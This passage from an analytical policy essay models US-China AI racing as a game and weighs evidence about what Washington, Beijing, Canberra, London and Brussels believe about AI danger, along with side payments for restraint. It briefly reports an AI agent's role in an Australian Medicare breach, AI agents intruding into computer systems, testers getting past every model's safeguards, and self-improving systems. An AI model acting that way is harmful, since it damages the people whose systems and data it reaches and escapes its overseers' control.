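Helping the follower with safety may encourage it to race. Stafford and colleagues warn that when rivals are not using the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can encourage them to start. The same can happen in the model of Roussel and colleagues. If C is 4, a follower that trusts the leader to pause will pause too. But if the leader gives it safety techniques that cut the risk of racing from 15% to 10% without slowing it down, racing becomes the follower's better choice, and the risk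 of catastrophe rises from zero to about 4%. Such help would need to come with an agreement not to race, or make racing so safe that it hardly mattered whether the follower raced.

### A follower that is far behind

The compensation the follower requires falls as the gap grows, because racing adds less and less to its chance of winning. These figures again assume that C is 2, W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader pauses.

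| Gap | Follower's chance of winning if it alone races | Follower's price | Leader's loss if the follower races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38% | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 18% | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.01 | 0.03 |

At a gap of 0.5, the follower still prefers to race, but only because racing costs it nothing in this model. Real frontier development is expensive, and if the extra cost of racing were more than about 0.01 of a safe win, the follower would give up without any payment or assurance. A distant follower is therefore a third case, in which the best offer may be a very small payment or none.

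Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, show that a follower far behind the leader may keep racing. In their model, states pay for research but also benefit from ordinary AI advances. If those benefits are small, a follower that falls far enough behind stops on its own. If they are large, it continues even with almost no chance of winning, and a deal to stop must compensate it for those benefits too. The leader may refuse, because such a weak rival hardly threatens its lead. In one example with high stakes, the two can reach a deal only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the follower would rather race, and at three or more, the leader would rather not share its technology.

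A follower may close the gap if the leader pauses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. It assumes a calendar lag of six months, but the catch-up time could be shorter if the follower learns from the leader's work. In the table above, a gap that shrank from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the follower's price about ninefold. A leader planning a long pause should therefore calculate the price at the gap it expects later as well as at today's gap.

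### How far to trust the model

The paper by Roussel and colleagues is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. One line of algebra in its appendix is wrong, though the thresholds given there follow from the payoffs. The assumptions behind the numbers are a bigger concern.

The 15% risk is the most important of these. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. But those researchers were judging the danger of advanced AI in general. In the model, the figure should measure only the extra danger from racing, and the model assumes that ASI built after a pause is perfectly safe. The 15% also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, so changing it alters both the danger and the speed gain. With a gap of 0.2 and C at 2, a risk of 5% would put the follower's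 price at about 0.04. A risk of 30% would turn the game into a stag hunt, in which neither state would need payment but both would need assurance.

In this model, one state still wins after a pause, and compensation of 0.09 is enough only if a follower that pauses keeps its 12% chance of a safe win. If the follower had to give up ASI for good while the leader carried on carefully, it would get nothing from restraint and would want 0.21. Roussel and colleagues describe σ partly as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible at all, but in their equations somebody always builds it.

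Each state also chooses only once. This matters most in Subversion, where a leader that has paused might change its mind when it sees the follower catching up. Fudenberg and Koh let their two firms respond to each other continuously, and in their model a racing follower can help bring about restraint. The leader pauses or slows to a safe pace, the follower races until it catches up, and both then keep to the safe pace. The follower receives no payment, but the advantage the leader gives up works much like one.

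For this to work, the leader must expect the follower to slow down once it has caught up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts slightly ahead of a follower that will race forever. If the leader slows down until the follower draws level and then races, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial rate of profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start, so it never slows down. If capabilities are already too far ahead of safety research, the leader races even against a follower that would have slowed. A government may also value its lead more than a firm does, and might refuse to let a rival catch up.

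Finally, Roussel and colleagues assume that both states agree on C and on how dangerous racing is. With the gap at 0.2, a follower that puts C at 1 would want about 0.15 in compensation to pause, even if the leader is sure that C is 2. A follower that puts C at 4 would want nothing, as long as it trusted the leader. The follower may also believe that it would race more safely than others, a belief that Tan suggests developers tend to hold. If it puts its own risk at 5% even at full speed, and C at 2, the compensation it wants rises to about 0.20. A leader that calculated compensation from its own estimate of the danger would offer less than half of that.

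## Finding out what Washington and Beijing believe

The payment a state wants for pausing depends heavily on what it believes about the danger, so anyone preparing an offer has to find out what the two governments believe. Asking them is not enough, because a government has a reason to understate the danger if it hopes to be paid and to exaggerate it if it wants its rival to stop.

### Three beliefs that sound alike

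An official who calls AI a threat may believe that advanced AI is dangerous, that racing endangers their own state, or that the danger would fall if the rival held back. Only the last two beliefs affect which game the state is in.

Suppose a government expects to lose 40 from AI accidents and misuse, including 35 that it would lose even if both states developed AI carefully. Racing adds only 5 to its losses, less than the 16 it would gain by racing, so the government is in a prisoner's dilemma. Its ministers could still sound as alarmed as those of a government that blames racing for all 40. Whether a deal would make them any safer depends on what they believe about the rival.

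Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, leads the American side in talks with China. Avcioglu (2026), in *US can hold AI talks with China*, reports that in May Bessent wanted the two countries to agree on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Both countries could act on a fear of AI in the wrong hands without slowing their own AI development. Bessent added that the talks were possible because the United States was in the lead.

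### Ranking the evidence

Evidence helps distinguish the two games to the extent that it is more likely in one than in the other. Suppose a state in a stag hunt has a 95% chance of declaring that humans must control AI, and a state in a prisoner's dilemma has an 80% chance. An analyst who starts with even odds and hears the declaration should then put the chance of a stag hunt at 54%. Now suppose the state instead publicly halts its most advanced training run, which has a 30% chance of happening in a stag hunt and a 3% chance in a prisoner's dilemma. Starting again from even odds, the analyst should put the chance of a stag hunt at 91%. These percentages are invented, but they show why acts that sacrifice an advantage deserve more weight than speeches.

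Binding rules rank second, because a government that enforces them burdens its own companies. An analyst should check whether a rule limits the development of AI or only its sale and use. Internal documents rank third. The people who write them have less reason to posture for a rival, but each document may give only one department's view, and the British memorandum on the Seistan railway shows that even a candid author can leave out the case that matters most. Wargames and surveys of officials rank fourth, because participants lose nothing by their answers, and speeches rank last.

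Spending on data centres is a costly act, but it cannot show what a government would do if its rival had verifiably stopped, because a state races both in a prisoner's dilemma and in a stag hunt where it doubts its rival. In the invented example, a state's failure to halt its training run lowers the chance of a stag hunt only from 50% to 42%.

Wargames and surveys can help show how officials rank their choices, because the organiser decides what the rival does. Officials could play the same scenario twice, once after learning that the rival is racing and once after learning that inspectors have confirmed its restraint. Those who race both times rank the choices as in a prisoner's dilemma, and those who race only against a racing rival rank them as in a stag hunt. A survey could give officials the same two situations and then ask what payment would change their answers. The answers would be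 a better guide to which game officials think they are in than to the payment they would require, because no participant would be giving up a real AI industry.

### Washington

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to victory. The plan also backs research on understanding and controlling AI systems, along with government tests of frontier models for national security risks. Its drafters evidently saw dangers in AI, but these measures are ways to make racing safer, and the case for them does not depend on what China does.

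After his summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop its progress because it was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the US led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and he did not want to share the technology. Rendall and colleagues also quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These statements express a wish to win and a fear of losing, but give no sign that he thinks racing could ruin the winner.

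Taken at face value, Trump's remarks fit a deadlock better than a prisoner's dilemma, because a leader who expects to win may prefer the race to mutual restraint.

His confidence in the American lead is also a clue to how he rates the danger. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a leader that is 0.2 ahead races only if it expects the follower to race and thinks uncontrolled superintelligence is less than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. Nobody knows what a one-year lead would be on that scale. Still, a president who thought the lead was comfortable and the danger large could slow down without giving up much. A leader's refusal to slow down is therefore better evidence of low concern about accidents than a follower's refusal.

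The White House accord with six AI companies, also from September, shows some concern about accidents. But it is voluntary and commits the government to nothing, so it is only slightly stronger evidence of Washington's beliefs than a speech.

The most costly American act is a rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The licences are meant to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres abroad, and companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the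 National Security Council wrote the rule. The Treasury also leads the dialogue with China.

The rule is strong evidence that Washington fears losing its lead. It slows China but not the United States, which a state might want in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Trump has also suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist, which fits a policy of preserving the US lead.

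Trump sounded a little more cautious in Shenzhen. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that he called having safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" a positive thing, then said he and Xi had not discussed definitions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in the same week he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI and described it as almost completely good, with some bad elements that people had to watch. He evidently believes AI has dangers, but he did not connect them to the speed of development.

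On 20 November, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This resembles Tan's saviour premium, the extra reason to race that a state has when it trusts its own AI more than its rival's.

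Other American politicians disagree. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A future Congress or president might value restraint more than Trump does, so a deal that suits one administration might not suit another.

### Beijing

Xi's statement in Shenzhen came closer to describing a danger that depends on both states. According to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he said the two countries should coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. But coordination does not have to mean slowing down. A state that is behind also benefits if the leading state becomes more cautious, so Xi would have a reason to say this in either game.

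Chinese state media often discuss other dangers. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on the September summit, names false information, leaks of personal data, entrenched algorithmic bias and malicious use. A government could worry about all of these without thinking racing might destroy it. The commentary also says AI must stay under human control, but it presents the dialogue as a way to combine safety with joint research and closer industrial ties.

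China's binding rules deal mainly with AI that reaches the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments for public services that could sway opinion. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a frontier system as fast as it liked without breaching the measures. They are good evidence that Beijing will burden its companies to control information, but not that it fears an uncontrolled superintelligence.

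China's industrial plans show how much it wants the benefits of AI. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on use and targets more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. That focus suggests a smaller gain from racing, but the 2017 goal was to lead, so the plans are also consistent with a fear of falling behind.

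The clearest Chinese comments on a slowdown come from a forum in Hong Kong, held after Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had used essays dated 30 November to call for more caution. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports three responses. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development matters more than anything else, and that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted safety standards and mandatory incident reports, as in civil aviation, without slowing innovation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said AI systems had already begun to help improve themselves, but he too preferred monitoring to a slowdown.

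These government advisers take the danger of losing control seriously but deny that slower development is the right answer. Their view is more informative than a general appeal for cooperation, because advisers who only wanted America to lose its lead might have welcomed the calls to slow down. However, they do not make the government's decisions.

Analysts disagree over whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear bent on doing so. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel reported by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates any talks on cooperation. Both could be right, since a state can try to match its rival's present models without aiming for superintelligence.

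China's chip purchases are ambiguous evidence of what Beijing believes. Bessent, who has an interest in describing China as far behind, says that Chinese firms have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence, because China wants to build its own. A state racing as fast as possible would presumably buy every good chip it could get, but a state preparing for a long race might accept a delay now so that Washington could not cut off its supply later.

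The reason for any Chinese restraint matters as much as the restraint. If Beijing holds back because it fears losing control of AI, it has the preferences of a stag hunter. If it holds back because it doubts that superintelligence is possible or lacks the chips to pursue it, new evidence or better chips could start it racing. If Washington mistook this second kind of restraint for fear of losing control, it would be relying on a belief that Beijing did not hold.

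### What the two governments agreed

At the September summit, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for incidents. They published separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
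| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The American text uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI", although the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the American term. Trump calls AI of every kind "super intelligence", so the term does not show that Washington wanted to discuss systems far more capable than people. The two passages otherwise nearly match. Both mention benefits and risks, and neither contains a promise to slow down.

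Neither government made clear what the channel is for. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident, although American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Each government would first have to make its companies report such incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for alerts.

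The channel addresses a fear of accidents, especially those that look like attacks. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not deliberate. A quick explanation might prevent a war, but the two states could use the channel while both were racing, so their agreement to open it does not show that either would rather hold back.

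The channel could even raise the price of restraint slightly, because it makes racing safer. Suppose the racing gain is 16, the shared loss is 20 and a state is 50% confident that its rival will hold back. Its price is then 6. If the channel cuts the shared loss to 18, the price rises to 7, and it returns to 6 only if the channel also raises the state's confidence to about 56%. News of accidents may not raise confidence that much, since a rival can report every accident honestly and still train its next model as fast as possible.

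Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. Shared testing methods would show each government what careful development could look like on the other side. Each would also need to see the other's test results, or at least know that the other acts on them, to be confident that its rival was developing AI carefully.

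China Daily answered two days later with the editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), which supported dialogue but accused Washington of promoting cooperation while restricting technology exports to China. If Beijing takes the chip rules as proof that Washington wants to win, they weaken the confidence in American restraint that the dialogue is supposed to build.

Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. VOA found no such agreement in the written statements from the meeting. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It adds that in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to TechRadar's *Trump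 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the new understanding.

The understanding suggests that both leaders fear a war started by a machine's mistake. But it concerns the use of AI, so either country could honor it while developing AI as fast as possible. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition.

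The separate exchange between officials was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which said that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led a first round in September. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the exchange as due that month and proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It remains unconfirmed whether the exchange took place on the 27th or what came of it, so it should count only as a plan to talk.

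### A limit or a first step

McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the present relationship allows. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Beijing wants almost the opposite. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in 2025 to set rules and make AI a public good for all countries. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that after the September summit a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, though he also welcomed talks with Washington.

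Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution is more hopeful. She expected no breakthrough in November, but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Her colleague Kyle Chan thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, although he considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. McGuire accepts that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

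If the channel is a first step towards assurance, we should see the governments define incidents, appoint staff and share facts that would embarrass them, and then let each other check something about development itself, such as the size of a training run. If they keep announcing talks without doing any of this, McGuire's reading will look more plausible. By late November, the two governments had announced nothing beyond exchanging information and promises.

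### How far the record fits each game

| Game | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | The chip rule and the Action Plan fit, but Trump has not said that he would prefer mutual restraint to a race. | The goal of leading by 2030 fits, as does the advisers' refusal to slow down. |
| Stag hunt | Ansari's call for a pause fits better than anything the administration has said or done. | Xi's appeal for coordination fits, but he did not propose a mutual slowdown. |
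| Deadlock | Trump's remarks about keeping the American lead fit well. | The advisers' priority on development fits, if the government shares it. |

The present American administration's record fits a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock better than a stag hunt. The support for a deadlock comes mostly from Trump's speeches, which are the weakest kind of evidence, and he may be bargaining. China's record is harder to read. Its leaders talk more about shared danger, but its rules leave laboratories free to race, and a wish to catch up would explain much of its behaviour. Neither government has shown, by giving something up, that it would hold back if the other did.

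An offer by either government to stop if the other stopped would be strong evidence against a deadlock. It would not show whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because in both games each side prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. In a stag hunt, a government would still hold back if it were sure that its rival had stopped and that nobody would catch it cheating, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would race.

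## Finding out what other governments believe

Most governments have no frontier AI programme, or only a small one. They would lose less than the United States or China by forgoing frontier AI, so they are cheaper to compensate and more likely to receive an offer. TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor* cites a report to the European Commission that counts 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and two from Europe, including Britain.

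Nearly all the danger to a government in this position comes from other countries' laboratories, so an analyst has to find out both how much the government fears AI and whose AI it fears. In the table below, "restraint" means forgoing a frontier programme.

| What the government fears | Effect on its own price of restraint | Effect on what it would pay for restraint elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in its own programme | Lowers it | None |
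| Accidents in other countries' programmes | Usually none | Raises it |
| Dependence on foreign AI | Raises it, because a home-grown system is worth more | May raise it slightly, because a slower leader is easier to catch |

### Canberra

Australia's government fears other countries' AI and its own dependence on it, but has shown almost no fear of AI that Australians might build. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a July 2026 speech, Prime Minister Albanese said that no government could "press pause" on AI, and that trying to would cut Australia off from the benefits and leave it open to "risks created elsewhere". He also warned against leaving the country's security to "foreign monopolies" and wanted frontier AI companies to invest in Australia.

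The mandatory standards he announced that day dealt mainly with data centres, energy and copyright. Even these were a change in policy because, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*, the government had dropped plans for a dedicated AI law in 2025 and relied on existing laws and voluntary standards instead.

*From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) explains that Australia's parliament set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August. OpenAI told the Australian authorities three weeks later what its agent had done in the Medicare breach, so the breach became one subject of a general inquiry. On 10 November the government said it would make AI companies report security breaches and submit frontier models to independent evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Computertrends'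 *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* adds that a new regulator would be able to impose penalties, and that the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) says the committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside frontier laboratories. It also suggests that laboratories training models offshore could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.

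These rules would burden OpenAI and Anthropic much more than Australia, which has no frontier developer. They are therefore weaker evidence of what the Australian government would give up than similar US rules would be for the US government. Australia would lose more by turning away data centres. LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies are waiting for clearance for large Australian sites where they have agreed to be the main buyers of computing power. The committee also recommends giving Australian agencies early access to models trained in the country, so it assumes that such training will go ahead.

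So after the breach, Australia demanded more of foreign companies but was just as keen to host them. The price formula shows why these positions are consistent. Suppose Australia would gain 4 units from its own frontier programme. Accidents from that programme would do it 1 unit of harm, nearly all from disasters that would also hit other countries, so its private loss, h, is close to zero. Foreign accidents will do it 40 units of harm whether or not it builds anything. Restraint would spare Australia only the 1 unit of harm from its own programme, so its price is 4 − 1 = 3.

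Now suppose the breach persuades the Australian government to expect losses of 80 from foreign accidents. Its price for giving up a national programme is still 3, because Australian restraint still saves only 1. But if restraint abroad would remove half of the foreign danger, the most Australia would pay for it rises from 20 to 40. Australian ministers who talk about rogue agents might therefore contribute to a payment to somebody else, but they would not give up a national programme cheaply.

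Fear of foreign accidents can still lower the price of Australia's restraint if that restraint influences other countries. If it made the leading states 5 percentage points more likely to show restraint, it would be worth an extra 1 to Australia when the foreign danger was 40, reducing the price to 2, and an extra 2 when the danger was 80, reducing the price to 1. Albanese thinks Australia's land and energy let it "set the terms" for AI companies, which would give it some influence. But refusing to host a data centre makes Australia safer only if the company doesn't build it somewhere else.

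### London

Britain's government knows more about the danger than Australia's and has become more openly worried. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, from February 2025, Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, though he still wanted it to study how AI could undermine human control.

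The AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after two years of testing. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, its testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, though on newer models this took hours instead of minutes. By November 2026 the institute was advising Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Its letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, adds that AI companies are getting closer to systems that improve themselves without human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records Burnham calling this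 a "dangerous tipping point".

Britain's latest budget put another £500 million towards testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart. This spending shows that the government takes the danger from AI seriously, but it would want testing and defences whether the danger came from British laboratories or foreign ones.

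The UK government has done less on legislation. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blamed competing priorities for the lack of a bill more than a year later. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress under Burnham either. Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, written by the campaign group ControlAI. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that it would also restrict "precursors", the inputs that could help somebody build such a system. But the government does not back the bill, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

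In September, ministers rejected a proposed power to shut down a malfunctioning model in an emergency. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". In the terms of the formula, the government thinks British restraint would remove very little of the loss Britain expects, so the rejection need not mean that ministers are unworried.

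The argument is weaker for Britain than for Australia because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A strict British law could slow part of one of the world's leading AI programmes, at least until Google moved the work. Britain would lose jobs and investment, and Google would lose much of what it stood to gain from racing. If only the British government were compensated, Google might still have strong reasons to resist the law or leave.

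The British government also worries about dependence. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave as technology secretary, Kendall (2026) said that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier. She wanted Britain to become so important to the supply of AI technology that nobody could cut it out. The United States has since shown how easily it can do so. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that the White House barred Britain from the latest American models and relented only after lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The institute therefore depends partly on American goodwill even for its knowledge of the danger.

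Narayan has told developers not to release systems whose risks they cannot control. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objects that his October plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

### Brussels and Paris

The European Union wants the leading AI developers to slow down while Europe moves faster. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that frontier development should slow, above all on models that help build their successors. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she offered to discuss with the leading laboratories how the EU could support their efforts to slow down. On 30 November she said Europe might be behind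 in building frontier models and that "we need to speed up here", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

The two statements are compatible if she thinks a European programme would add little to the danger. Europe is spending money to develop AI faster. The Commission has invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", backed by €10 billion of public funds. These are large computing centres where European companies could train advanced models. TRT Haber reports that she wants no further delay in building them. Asked whether Europe's focus on industrial uses meant giving up on general-purpose frontier models, she said industry was only the starting point.

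Fear of dependence explains much of this. Von der Leyen pointed out that the United States had limited foreign access to its most advanced models in June, and that in October China had proposed export controls on model parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned that whoever controls the best models has a "kill switch" and could cut Europe off to coerce or punish it. The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026), which covers his speech, reports that 70% to 80% of Europeans use American AI models.

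Suppose that a state would lose 10 if it were cut off from foreign models, and that having its own programme would prevent the whole loss. A 10% chance of being cut off then adds 1 to the compensation it would need for restraint, and a 40% chance adds 4. The American restrictions in June have therefore probably raised the compensation Europeans would need. Australia, Britain and the EU are all close to Washington, so India or the Gulf states may have at least as much reason to fear being cut off.

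Fear of foreign AI can also increase the compensation a government wants. Von der Leyen warned that adversaries would soon have models capable of hacking on a new scale, and argued in the same speech that Europe needed its own AI, particularly for national security. In the Australian example, a national programme gave no protection against foreign systems. If it could prevent a tenth of the foreign loss, the programme would be worth another 4 when that loss was 40 and 8 when it was 80. Alarming a government with such a programme about other countries' AI would therefore make it want more compensation for giving up its own.

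The EU has gone further than Britain or Australia in regulating frontier models. Its AI Act requires developers who offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them, and it can require them to restrict or withdraw a model. European developers have to comply too, so the law also burdens the EU's own industry. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is better evidence of concern about the models Europeans might use than about those they might train.

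### What a signature costs

Joint declarations are much weaker evidence of what any one government believes. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration set no limits on development and required no inspections, so a government could sign it whether it feared its own laboratories, feared only its rivals' or just wanted to be included in the discussions. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on defining the level at which AI risks become severe, but they did not promise to stop development at that level.

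Refusing to sign can be just as hard to interpret. The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025. Britain complained that the statement dealt too little with national security, and in the same month it renamed its AI institute to emphasise security. Britain's refusal is therefore not evidence that it was unconcerned about dangerous AI.

Participants in technical cooperation give up a little more, since they have to share staff time and some of their knowledge. The British AI Security Institute belongs to an international network that met before the New Delhi summit of February 2026 and published an account of where its members agree on evaluating AI. Von der Leyen has promised joint work with Britain and Canada on evaluating and verifying advanced models. These projects might eventually help countries check whether others are holding back,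 but none requires a country to hold back now.

Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies, which includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its November 2027 summit. He proposes that humans should be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors, but he does not propose slowing AI development.

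The compact's independent checks would mostly affect American and Chinese companies, so signing it would reveal more about what the United States believes than about what Australia believes. Britain could send a stronger signal by imposing legal requirements on Google DeepMind whether or not the United States signed, and the EU could do so by offering to delay its gigafactories if the frontrunners slowed down.

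## Setting the side payment when racing pays

A government may conclude that the state it is bargaining with faces a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance alone won't be enough to secure restraint. In the running example, where the racing gain g is 16 and the shared loss c is 10, the price of restraint is 6 for a state that trusts its rival to hold back and 16 for one that expects its rival to race.

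### The terms of the payment

An outsider that wants both states to hold back could promise each 16 for doing so, or 32 in total. It could get the same result for 12 by making each payment depend on what the rival does. A state that held back would get 6 if its rival also held back, and 16 if its rival raced. Holding back would then be at least as good as racing whatever the rival did, and if both states held back, the outsider would pay each only 6. The extra 10 equals c, so the outsider is in effect insuring each state against the danger that the other creates.

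The state must lose the payment if it races. If it receives 6 in advance and keeps the money either way, it ends up with 66 by holding back and 72 by racing alone, so racing is still better by 6.

Instalments also fail if the payments still to come are ever worth less than the gain from racing. Suppose the state could gain 6 by starting to race in any year, and the outsider promises it 1 a year for ten years. Ignoring interest, the promise is worth 10 at the start but only 5 after five years, when the state would gain more by racing. To prevent this, the remaining payments have to be worth at least 6 for as long as that gain is available. If the state discounts the future by 5% a year, 0.3 a year with no end date is enough, because the remaining payments are always worth 6.

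The side payment may also have to rise. If the gap between first and second place widened from 80 to 120 as AGI came closer, g would rise to 24, and even a trusting state would want a payment of 14 instead of 6.

### Paying, punishing and sharing

A payment for restraint is one way to change the payoffs. Others include a penalty for racing, which makes racing less attractive, and giving the loser a share of the winner's gains, which makes losing less bad. The table gives one state's payoffs when the same terms apply to both states.

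| Change | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Payment of 8 for restraint | 66 | 68 | 50 | 42 | Stag hunt |
| Penalty of 8 for racing | 58 | 60 | 42 | 34 | Stag hunt |
| Winner gives the loser 20 | 58 | 60 | 50 | 42 | Stag hunt |

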